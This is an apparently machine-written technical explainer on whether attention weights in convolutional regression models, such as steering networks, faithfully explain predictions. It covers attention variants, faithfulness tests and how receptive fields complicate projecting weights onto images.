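# Attention weights over convolutional layers as explanations of regression models

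## Convolutional regression models and the parts of attention

A convolutional regression model is a neural network that turns an image, or another input with a fixed layout such as a sound clip, into a number. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained one at NVIDIA to steer a car, using recordings of human driving that totalled about 72 hours by March 2016. The network takes one frame from a camera behind the windshield and outputs a steering command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns onto other roads. Its only training signal was the human driver's steering, without labels for lane markings or road edges.

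Suppose the network outputs a sharp left turn and an engineer wants to know which parts of the image produced it. She can't find out by reading the network's roughly 250,000 learned parameters. A common remedy is to add a step called attention, which gives each region of a hidden layer a share of the total weight before the network computes its output. These shares can be drawn over the image as a map of the regions the model seems to use. Judging such a map requires some knowledge of the parts of the network that produce it, starting with the convolutional layers.

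### From pixels to a feature map

A colour image enters the network as a stack of grids, one for each channel (red, green and blue, for instance). A convolutional layer slides a small block of learned numbers, the kernel, across that stack. At each position, the layer multiplies every number in the kernel by the input value beneath it and adds the products to get one cell of the output. It uses the same kernel at every position. Each kernel produces its own output grid, so a layer with 64 kernels has 64 output channels. A simple nonlinear function usually follows, often one that replaces negative values with zero.

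The stride is how far the kernel moves between stops. With a stride of 2, each side of the output is about half as long as the input's. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the exact length along one axis:

$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

Here $i$ is the length of the input, $k$ the length of the kernel, $s$ the stride and $p$ the number of zeros added at each end. NVIDIA's network has three convolutional layers with 5×5 kernels and a stride of 2, followed by two with 3×3 kernels and a stride of 1. If an image 80 pixels high and 160 wide passes through layers like these, with $p = 2$ in the first three and $p = 1$ in the last two, the first three layers reduce its height from 80 to 40 to 20 to 10 and its width from 160 to 80 to 40 to 20. The last two leave both unchanged. With 64 kernels in the final layer,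 the output is 10×20×64, the same shape that Kim and Canny (2017) used for a steering network with attention in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*.

Dumoulin and Visin describe that block of numbers as 64 feature maps, one per kernel. For attention, it is more useful to treat it as a single feature map with 200 positions, each holding a vector of 64 activations.

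The positions in the feature map keep the rough spatial order of the image. Since the kernel moves across the input in sequence, the top-left position comes from a patch in the top left of the image, and its right-hand neighbour from a patch slightly further right. Dumoulin and Visin present this as a reason to use convolution, because a fully connected layer, which links every input to every output, flattens the image into a list and ignores the layout. The order is only rough because each position draws on a patch (its receptive field) that overlaps heavily with its neighbours' patches.

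Bojarski and colleagues displayed the activations of their network's first two layers for an image of an unpaved road, and the outline of the road was plainly visible. For an image of a forest with no road, the activations were mostly noise. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two images and the two earliest layers. Three fully connected layers between the last convolutional layer and the steering command can mix information from every position, so displaying a layer's activations doesn't show what the steering depends on.

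### Predicting a number

Regression means predicting a real number. In the NVIDIA case, the number is $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius in metres. This number is negative for a left turn, positive for a right turn, and zero for straight ahead, when $r$ is infinite. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction $\hat{y}$ and the recorded value $y$. NVIDIA used the squared error, $(\hat{y}-y)^2$, averaged over the examples. The main alternative is the absolute error, $|\hat{y}-y|$.

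The choice of loss matters most when some recordings are bad. An error ten times as large adds a hundred times as much to the loss under squared error, but only ten times as much under absolute error, so a few wrong labels can greatly change what a model trained with squared error learns. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) also describes a compromise, the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones.

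A classifier, by contrast, picks from a list of categories by computing one score per category and converting the scores to probabilities. The difference in architecture is small. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression* (2018), a regression model is commonly made by replacing the last layer of a convolutional classifier with one that outputs the number directly. Regression can also be used for classification. Wang and Yang (2017), in *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection via Deep Convolutional Networks for Discriminative Localization*, graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 by regression with squared error, then converted the predictions to categories using cutoffs at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

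Classifiers and regression models differ more in what there is to explain. The question "Why did the model answer cat?" implies a contrast with "not cat", and the classifier has a decision boundary between the two. A predicted price of 1,200 dollars has no such boundary. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the person asking has to supply the contrast, for example by asking why the model predicted 1,200 dollars and not the usual 1,000. They call the second figure the reference value. They also want the explanation to be in the unit of the prediction, so that each part of the input accounts for a number of dollars. Zero is a natural reference value for steering, since it means straight ahead, but a poor one for a network that estimates age from a photograph of a face. Different reference values can give different explanations of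 the same prediction.

### Query, key and value

Attention computes a weighted sum of a set of vectors, with weights that depend on the input. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) set out the now-standard form in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their translation network had no convolutions, but the same arithmetic also applies to the positions of a feature map.

Each position supplies a key and a value. The key is the vector used for matching and the value is the vector that gets passed on. A third vector, the query, stands for what the network is looking up. The attention step compares the query with every key by taking their dot product: it multiplies matching entries and adds the results, which gives a large score when the two vectors point the same way. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every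 share is positive and together they sum to one. These shares are the attention weights. The last step multiplies each value by its weight and adds everything up. For many queries at once,

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax works on each row separately.

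Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of length 64, so they divided by 8. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first position would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that softmax has extremely small gradients when scores are this large, which would slow training. The scale of the scores, as well as their order, also affects how sharp an attention map looks. The three positions rank the same in both cases, but the map with scaled scores would look soft, while the one without scaling would show a single bright spot.

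Softmax weights also sum to one whatever the input is. Given the forest picture with no road, an attention step would still give some position the highest weight. A high weight only means that a position scored higher than the others, which may not mean much. The weight also has no sign or unit, so it can't distinguish a region that pushes the steering left from one that pushes it right, and it doesn't measure a contribution in units of $1/r$. Attention weights therefore fall well short of the kind of explanation Letzgus and colleagues ask for.

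### Saliency maps and the two questions behind them

A saliency map gives each pixel of the input a score for how much it matters to the output, usually drawn as a heat map over the image. Usage is loose. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, note that some authors mean only maps made from gradients and others mean any map of this sort, and they avoid the term for that reason. In the broad sense an attention map is a saliency map, and there are three other well-known ways to make one:

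- Gradients: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, score each pixel by the size of the output's derivative with respect to it, so that the brightest pixels are those where a slight change moves the output most.
- Occlusion: Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slide a grey square over the image and record how the output changes at each location.
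- Class activation mapping: Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, multiply each channel of the last convolutional layer by its weight in the output layer, add the channels together and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

All three papers deal with image classifiers. The computation is easy to adapt to regression. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues replace the class score with the predicted number. Wang and Yang did this with class activation mapping on their retina images, and the cells of their map add up to the predicted grade. Letzgus and colleagues nonetheless advise against using classification methods on regression models unmodified. Both points can be right, because an unmodified method runs but often explains the prediction relative to a reference value of zero, which may not be what anyone wanted explained.

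An attention map takes almost no extra computation, because the network already computes the weights to make its prediction. One difficulty in reading the map is working out which part of the input a weight refers to. If a 10×20 grid covers an 80×160 image, each cell nominally corresponds to its own 8×8 block of pixels, but the network computed the vector in that cell from a wider patch, and the information could have come from anywhere in it.

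A high attention weight may not mean that the prediction depends on what is at that location. Zeiler and Fergus found a similar mismatch in an image classifier without attention. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest feature responded to people's faces, but the output depended on a dog. Attention weights are not activations, but the same mismatch can occur because the match between query and key determines the weight, and later layers may do very little with the weighted value. Kim and Canny describe some of the regions their steering network attended to as "spurious".

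### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that people often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

NVIDIA's steering network provides an example of each. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, highlighted the parts of the road image where the feature maps were most active. They averaged the channels of each layer, enlarged the topmost average to the size of the layer below, multiplied it by that layer's average, and repeated this down to the pixels. The highlights fell on lane lines, the bases of cars and the grass at the road's edge, but not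 on a crosswalk line. A human driver would use much the same cues, so the map is plausible.

The maps can't show more than that, because the method uses only the convolutional layers and not the three fully connected layers that produce the steering command. Two networks with the same convolutional layers would produce identical maps even if one steered by the parked cars and the other ignored them.

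The NVIDIA team also tested faithfulness. They split each image into the highlighted regions, widened by 30 pixels, and the background. Then they shifted one part sideways, held the other still, and fed the altered image to the network. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the background had a much smaller effect. This is the right kind of evidence because it measures the network's output rather than a viewer's approval. However, Bojarski and colleagues did not compare the result with shifting randomly chosen regions of the same size. A mask that covered most of the image would also pass their test, and the 30-pixel margin makes the mask considerably bigger.

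Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such tests should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation isn't shown to be faithful by people working better with it. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though every heat map would be unfaithful. Nor do they exempt attention from testing because it is part of the model. They hold that the claim that a component is "inherently interpretable" should be tested like any other.

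They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and propose measuring how faithful explanations are for a particular model, task or range of inputs. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this measurement an open problem, since the existing tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks or models.

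## How attention weights are computed from hidden activations

Testing whether an attention map is faithful requires knowing exactly which numbers it displays. Researchers use "attention" for several computations, most of which start the same way and differ mainly in where the query comes from.

### From a feature map to one weight per position

In a feature map like the steering network's, each of the 10×20 positions has 64 activations. A typical attention step multiplies each position's activation vector $x_i$ by one learned matrix to get a key, $k_i = W_k x_i$, and by another to get a value, $v_i = W_v x_i$. The matrices are the same at every position, so each multiplication is a convolution with a 1×1 kernel. A softmax over the scaled dot products of a single query $q$ with the keys then gives 200 weights $a_i$, one per position. The weighted sum of the values, $p = \sum_i a_i v_i$, replaces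 the whole feature map, and later layers compute the prediction from $p$. This method is called attention pooling.

A map with four positions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the query is (2, 0) and the keys also have two entries, so $d_k = 2$:

| Position | Key | Dot product | Divided by √2 | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.40 |
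| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Positions 1 and 3 get the same weight even though their keys differ, because the query's second entry is zero and so the second entry of each key has no effect. Position 4 has a key of all zeros and still gets a weight of 0.10. The values aren't used to calculate the weights, so two networks could produce this same map while passing completely different vectors to the layers that make the prediction.

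### A query from the whole image

A system that answers questions about pictures can use the question as its query, but an image classifier has no question to use. *Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the network's global feature vector $g$ as the query, which the last hidden layers compute from the entire image. The activation vectors $\ell_i$ at an earlier layer act as both keys and values, with a linear map to match lengths where necessary. Their weighted average $g_a$ replaces $g$ as the input to the final classification layer, so the network has to classify the image from the attention-weighted activations alone.

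They tried two ways of scoring a position. One is the dot product, $c_i = \ell_i \cdot g$, without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The other is additive, $c_i = u \cdot (\ell_i + g)$, where $u$ is a learned vector that is the same for every image.

Dot-product and additive scores behave very differently when $g$ changes. Jetley and colleagues computed $g$ from a picture centred on an object and used it as the query for a more cluttered picture containing the same kind of object. Attention increased at and around the matching object with dot-product scores, but the map didn't change with additive scores, and they concluded that the global vector $g$ "seems to be redundant" there. They noted that its entries were often a hundred times smaller than those of the local vectors.

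A simpler explanation is that $g$ can't affect the map, whatever its size. The additive score expands to $u \cdot \ell_i + u \cdot g$, and the second term is the same at every position. If $u$ is (2, 0) and $g$ is (5, 1), every score goes up by 10, which multiplies every exponential by $e^{10}$, and softmax divides that factor out. The additive version is therefore attention with a constant query, $u$. Training on the classification error also doesn't adjust the layers that feed only $g$. Weight decay, a routine penalty that shrinks parameters, would then gradually reduce them, which may be why $g$ was so small.

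The additive version had the lower error in five of six matched comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 categories). With attention at two layers, it cut the error of VGG, a standard convolutional classifier, from 30.6% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. But the same kind of attention made results slightly worse in a ResNet, whose shortcut connections let activations skip past layers.

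Jetley and colleagues placed attention at up to three layers of VGG (7, 10 and 13). They moved two pooling steps later in the network so that these layers would keep a finer grid. In a photograph of a climbing scene, the attention map at the shallowest layer was brightest on the rocky surroundings, the middle one on the harness and equipment, and the deepest on the central object. A model trained to tell bird species apart used attention only at the two deeper layers. Its layer 10 maps highlighted eyes and beaks, and its layer 13 maps highlighted plumage and feet. These few illustrated examples suggest that what a given layer highlights varies with the task.

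In a broader test, Jetley and colleagues compared the maps with the outlines of objects. They combined the maps from the last two levels, split the result into foreground and background, and measured the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area). The three-layer model trained on CIFAR-10 scored 48% for aeroplanes, 61% for cars and 41% for horses, compared with 10%, 20% and 30% for class activation mapping. These scores are good evidence of plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness, because a classifier might rely on the runway as much as the aeroplane.

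Weights at different layers also aren't comparable. Each layer has its own softmax, and the model joins the pooled vectors end to end before the final layer. A weight of 0.1 at layer 7 and one of 0.1 at layer 13 are shares of separate totals, and the final layer may rely much more on one pooled vector than the other.

### From categories to one number

Turning this classifier into a regression model takes little work. As with other convolutional classifiers, only the last layer has to change. A single vector $w$ takes the place of the matrix that computed the category scores, and the softmax after it disappears:

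$$\hat{y} = w \cdot g_a + b, \qquad g_a = \sum_i a_i \ell_i$$

The formula for the attention weights stays exactly as it was, although the network will learn different ones.

However, there is less reason to expect a readable map from a regression model than from a classifier. Jetley and colleagues designed the score to be high where a patch contains part of the image's dominant category. Predicting a steering angle involves no dominant category, and the evidence for the angle may be spread over both edges of a road.

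Weighted averaging also discards information that regression often needs. Suppose a network has to count cars, every car produces the same value vector, and the positions with cars receive all the weight. The average is then the same for ten cars as for twenty. The model can still count if earlier layers have encoded the number in the activations, but then an attention map that highlights the cars doesn't show how the model counts them.

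The sum also discards location, because it doesn't depend on the order of its terms. A cat's label is the same on either side of the picture, but the correct steering depends on whether a lane line is on the left or the right.

### A query from memory

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, added the lost location information back explicitly. Their model plays Atari video games by choosing actions and estimating future reward, so it is neither a plain regression model nor a classifier. A convolutional network with a recurrent layer processes each frame, and the model splits the resulting channels into keys and values. It attaches 64 fixed channels of cosine-like waves to both the keys and the values, and these waves identify each position in the grid.

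A small network computes four queries from the previous state of an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. Each query produces its own attention map through a dot product and softmax. The four pooled vectors are fed back to the LSTM with the queries, the last action and the last reward. Because the queries depend on the past, the same frame can give different maps at different moments in a game. Kim and Canny's steering network also computes its weights partly from a recurrent state.

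Each score is the sum of a content part, computed from the keys, and a location part, computed from the fixed channels. A position can therefore be bright on the attention map because of where it is, regardless of what the frame shows there. Mott and colleagues found, for example, that in Space Invaders the model kept spots of attention beside the player's ship, and the ship dodged when a bullet crossed one. Before the bullet arrived, the spot covered nothing of interest. An engineer who saw a similar spot on an empty patch of road might wrongly dismiss it as noise.

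To test whether the changing query mattered, Mott and colleagues trained two other versions on seven games. One had learned queries that never changed, and the other had no query and weighted each position by the length of its key. On a scale where 100% is human performance, the median score was 541% for the original and about 275% for each alternative. The original did better on every game except Seaquest, where enemies appear in a regular pattern.

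Comparing this with the additive model of Jetley and colleagues suggests that a constant query can be enough for a single photograph but works less well when the relevant region depends on earlier events. A constant query scores every image for the same features, which makes maps from different images easier to compare. The maps still differ because the keys change with the input.

### Self-attention and its many maps

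In self-attention, each position in the feature map produces a query, a key and a value. A feature map with 200 positions therefore has a 200×200 matrix of weights, where each row holds the weights for one query and sums to one. Drawing a single attention map over the input requires reducing these 40,000 weights to 200, one per position.

*Towards the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (Barbosa, Estrela and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression network that takes a simulated spectrum of light reflected from an Earth-like planet and predicts ten numbers: the abundances of six gases, and the planet's radius, gravity, surface pressure and temperature. The spectrum is a sequence of 141 or 151 brightness values, depending on the telescope design. The network applies two blocks of one-dimensional convolutions, then a self-attention layer with keys of length 16. It adds the attention layer's output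 to the layer's input, normalises the sum, and later averages over all positions before predicting the ten numbers.

The kernels in the second block are as long as the whole input spectrum, so each position in the activations that reach the attention layer can contain information from any wavelength. Barbosa and colleagues therefore describe the trained network loosely when they say that each query belongs to a wavelength bin. To interpret the predictions, they used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline spectrum to the actual one.

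To see how much the reduction to a map matters, suppose each position in the four-position example has its own query, equal to twice its key. Position 1 still has the query (2, 0).

| Query from | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 | Weight on 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Position 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Position 3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
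| Position 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

These maps all accurately display the same layer, yet position 1 ties for brightest in the first row and for dimmest in the second. In the average, only position 3 is brightest.

Averaging over queries has one good argument behind it. If a network averages the outputs of self-attention over all $N$ positions, the result is

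$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij} v_j = \sum_{j}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{ij}\right) v_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the weight that the query at position $i$ gives to position $j$. The average of each column is then exactly the share that position $j$'s value has in the pooled vector. In the spectrum network this holds only roughly, because the added input and the normalisation come between the attention and the averaging. For a network that reads its prediction from one particular position, that position's row would be the better choice.

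Most self-attention layers also have several heads, each with its own queries, keys, values and matrix of attention weights. The weights can differ between heads. *Functional Attentive Interpretable Regression* (2026) illustrates this with heatmaps from a regression model without convolutions, in which two queries and four heads give eight different distributions from one layer. Averaging the heads treats them as equally important, but the model multiplies their outputs by another learned matrix, which can make one head affect the output far more than another. Picking the head whose map looks most sensible is worse, because it selects for plausibility.

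How much the choice of query affects the attention map depends on the network. *Global Context Networks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) studied convolutional networks with one added self-attention layer and found that the maps for different queries were often nearly identical. It measured the cosine distance between maps, which for non-negative weights runs from 0 (the same pattern) to 0.5 (no overlap). In the most widely used version of the layer, the average distance was 0.020 for detecting objects, 0.004 for recognising actions in video and 0.115 for classifying images. The input vectors at the same positions were much further apart, at 0.30 to 0.40.

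They then replaced all the queries with one learned vector, so that every position shared a single attention map. Object detection accuracy was 38.1 on the standard scale, compared with 38.0 for full self-attention. So the full self-attention layers had used much more computation to learn something close to attention with a constant query.

Segmentation, which labels every pixel, was an exception, because the maps differed considerably between queries in three of the four versions that Cao and colleagues tried. A single map shared by all queries still gave comparable accuracy, so differences between rows of the matrix don't prove that the model needs them. None of these tasks consists of predicting one number from an image, so a regression model's maps might or might not differ between queries. An engineer could check by measuring the distance between rows, which takes little compute.

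### Weighting layers as well as positions

A model can also choose which layer to use. The model in *Joint Spatial and Layer Attention for Convolutional Networks* (Joseph, Derpanis and Qureshi, 2019) does this in a regression task, estimating a camera's position and orientation from a single photograph. At each of three steps, it uses a recurrent state to score four layers of a standard convolutional network and selects the layer with the highest score. During training, it adds random noise to the scores and replaces the hard choice with a softmax when computing gradients, because a hard choice has no useful gradient.

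Within the chosen layer, the model computes a softmax map over positions. The scoring is additive, like the version in which Jetley and colleagues' query cancelled out. Here the recurrent state does affect the map, because the model adds it to the activations and then applies a nonlinear step, setting negative results to zero, before it computes the scores.

On photographs of an old hospital, combining spatial attention with layer selection gave median errors of 1.36 metres and 3.95 degrees. Using only a spatial map on the final layer gave 1.76 metres and 4.44 degrees, and using only layer selection gave 2.36 metres and 6.28 degrees. On an indoor office scene, however, a spatial map on one well-chosen intermediate layer gave slightly lower errors than the combination. How often the model selected each layer varied widely between datasets.

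Each prediction therefore comes with three maps, possibly from three layers with grids of different sizes. Adding the maps together would hide which layer each came from, and a bright cell in a shallow layer covers a smaller part of the photograph than one in a deep layer.

### Gates without a query

Many papers use "attention" for mechanisms without queries or keys. *Beyond Convolution* (2026), a taxonomy of image-processing operations, treats spatial and channel attention separately from self-attention, as lightweight add-on modules for ordinary convolutional networks.

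*CBAM* (Woo, Park and colleagues, 2018) computes weights for both channels and positions. For the channels, it takes the average and maximum of each channel over all positions and passes both through a small network to get one weight per channel. For the positions, it takes the average and maximum over channels at each position and applies a 7×7 convolution to get one weight per position. It multiplies the feature map by the channel weights and then by the position weights.

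These numbers are gates. A sigmoid function maps each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, so the gates don't have to sum to one. The four scores from the worked example (1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0) would become gates of 0.80, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.50. Adding 10 to every score would leave softmax weights unchanged but push all four gates to nearly 1. A gated network can also turn every position down when an image contains nothing useful, which softmax can't do.

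A gate's absolute level is still hard to interpret, because the next layer can make up for a gate of 0.5 by doubling its parameters. The feature map also keeps its full grid, and later convolutions continue to mix the positions. Woo and colleagues inserted the module in every block of a ResNet, so no single map summarises the model. The module reduced the error of a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 categories, from 24.6% to 22.7%. To show which regions the network used, Woo and colleagues applied a separate gradient-based method, Grad-CAM.

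### Attention fitted to a frozen network

All of these designs include attention from the start and train it with the rest of the model. This is a problem for someone who wants to explain a network that is already trained, because adding attention and retraining produces a second network, which may have learned to use different evidence. The two versions of VGG on CIFAR-100 had error rates of 30.6% and 23.2%, so they gave different answers for some images.

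*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) instead adds an attention module to a trained image classifier and trains only the module. The module takes feature maps from several layers, enlarges them to a common size and combines them into one map per category, using a sigmoid to keep the values between 0 and 1. During training, *TAME* multiplies the input image by the map for the category the classifier predicted, then runs the masked image through the classifier again. The loss is low if the classifier still predicts that category, with extra penalties for large or fragmented maps.

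The TAME paper tested its maps on 2,000 images by keeping only the 15% of pixels that were brightest in each map. VGG-16's confidence in its original answer fell by 73% on average, compared with 74% to 84% for five other methods. On ResNet-50, TAME and Grad-CAM scored nearly the same. TAME needs one pass through the network per image, while RISE, which masks the image at random, used 4,000 on VGG-16. Some of TAME's success is unsurprising because its training rewards masks that preserve the classifier's answer, which is much the same as what the test measures.

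*TAME* does not compare its maps with those of Jetley and colleagues, on the grounds that theirs explain a different classifier, trained together with its attention. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) keeps this distinction and extends the method to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with self-attention. Jetley and colleagues' modified network uses its attention weights in every prediction, whereas the original network that TAME explains never uses the TAME module's weights. Those weights are a second model's estimate of which pixels are enough to preserve the original network's answer.

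The method could be adapted to regression by producing a single map and penalising the difference between the predictions for the masked and full images. The map would then have to keep both the regions that raise the prediction and those that lower it, because removing either would change the prediction. It would show both kinds of region in the same colour.

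## Projecting the weights back onto the input

The attention step in the driving network produces 200 weights, while the camera image has 12,800 pixels. Drawing the weights over the image requires a rule for which pixels each weight refers to. Most researchers stretch the grid of weights to the size of the image. Kim and Canny, for example, enlarged their 10×20 grid by a factor of eight in each direction, then smoothed it with a Gaussian filter.

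### What upsampling assumes

This enlargement is called upsampling. The crudest version gives all 64 pixels in an 8×8 block the weight of the corresponding cell. Bilinear interpolation places each weight at the centre of its block and gives the pixels in between a mixture of the four nearest weights. If two neighbouring cells have weights of 0.10 and 0.02, a pixel halfway between their centres gets 0.06. The network never computed that 0.06, and the smooth slope between the cells adds no information to the two original weights. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, warn that such smoothness leads non-experts to believe the method estimated a score for every pixel.

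Upsampling also assumes that a position represents the patch of image directly beneath it. The calculation uses only the sizes of the two grids, not the layers between them. Carmichael and colleagues point out that if a network swapped the rows and columns of its feature map, the upsampled map would therefore highlight the wrong places. Ordinary convolutional layers don't rearrange positions like this, so the assumption is roughly right about where a position's information is centred, but it is badly wrong about how far that information extends.

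### The receptive field

The receptive field of a position is the set of pixels that can affect its activation vector. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a recursion for its width. Start with one position in the last layer, so $r_L = 1$, and work backwards:

$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l)$$

Here $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the kernel length and stride of layer $l$, and $r_{l-1}$ is the number of cells in that layer's input that the position depends on. The kernels for $r_l$ neighbouring outputs start $s_l$ cells apart, so together they span $r_{l-1} = s_l(r_l - 1) + k_l$ cells.

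Kim and Canny give the kernel sizes of their steering network but not the order of its layers or the strides, so the calculation below assumes that both match NVIDIA's network.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Width in the layer's input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 1×1 + 2 = 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1×3 + 2 = 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2×5 + 3 = 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2×13 + 3 = 29 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 2×29 + 3 = 61 |

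An upsampled map therefore draws each cell as 8×8 pixels, although the cell can depend on a region of 61×61 pixels. That region has 58 times the area and covers 29% of the image. Horizontally neighbouring cells share 53 of their 61 columns. A pixel near the middle of the image can affect between 49 and 64 of the 200 cells.

Araujo and colleagues also derive where the field lies. Along one axis, position $u$ (counting from zero) has a field centred on

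$$c = u\,S - P + \frac{r_0 - 1}{2}$$

where $S$ is the product of all the strides and $P$ is the total padding, with each layer's padding multiplied by the strides of the layers before it. In the driving network, with padding of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, $S$ is 8 and $P$ is 30, so the centre is at pixel $8u$. The upsampled block runs from pixel $8u$ to pixel $8u+7$, and its centre is at $8u+3.5$. The whole map is thus 3.5 pixels too far to the right and too far down. This is a small error beside a 61-pixel field, but it costs nothing to correct.

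Near the edges, part of the receptive field falls on padding. The top-left position depends on only 31×31 real pixels, all below and to the right of its centre.

In deeper networks the receptive field often covers the whole input image. Araujo and colleagues calculated widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. All three networks usually take images about 224 pixels wide. The shortcut connections in a ResNet create several paths of different lengths from the input to each position. If all the paths are centred on the same place, the receptive field is that of the longest path. If they aren't, both the size and the relative location of the field can vary from one position to the next.

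An activation vector, and therefore its key and value, depends only on the pixels in its receptive field, but its attention weight can also depend on pixels outside it. Because the weights sum to one, a bright road sign in one corner of the image can lower the weight of a lane marking in another without changing anything in the lane marking's receptive field. The query may also depend on the whole image or, in Kim and Canny's network, on earlier frames. Projecting a weight back onto the input can therefore show where the weighted information came from, but not everything that made the weight high.

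### The effective receptive field

The pixels in a position's receptive field don't all affect its activation equally, because a pixel in the middle reaches the position through many paths and one at the edge through very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's effect in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, using the derivative of the position's activation with respect to that pixel. They define the effective receptive field as the region where this derivative is not negligible.

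The simplest case is a stack of one-dimensional layers with kernels of length 2, equal weights and no nonlinear steps. After four layers, the five input cells have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths to the output. These are binomial coefficients, which approach a Gaussian curve as layers are added. For $n$ layers with kernels of length $k$ and a stride of 1, the curve's standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

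The effective receptive field grows with the square root of the depth, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the depth, so the effective field takes up a smaller share of the full one in deeper networks. Luo and colleagues extended the argument to random weights and, under stronger assumptions, to networks that set negative activations to zero.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the driving network. With equal weights and no nonlinear steps, the influence on a position has a standard deviation of about 11 pixels along each axis. About 96% of the influence comes from the middle 45 of the 61 columns, and the corners of the 61×61 square contribute very little. The 8×8 block that upsampling assigns to the position supplies only about 6%.

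Trained networks differ from this idealised one. Luo and colleagues trained a network to label street scenes. Each position in the network had a full receptive field of 505×505 pixels, but the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. The network shrinks its input by a factor of 16, so an upsampled map would draw each cell as a 16-pixel block. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) measured nine trained image classifiers from the ResNet family. Their full fields ranged from 427 to 1,451 pixels, but the Gaussian curves fitted to their effective fields had standard deviations of only about 57 to 97 pixels. The standard deviation did not grow steadily with depth. It was about 75 pixels for an 18-layer network and about 60 for a 152-layer one. Even a standard deviation of 57 pixels is large for an image 224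 pixels wide, where each cell of the final grid covers 32 pixels.

The effective receptive field reduces the problem but does not remove it. Both groups describe the effect of small changes averaged over many inputs, so in a particular photograph a position might still depend heavily on something far from the centre of its receptive field.

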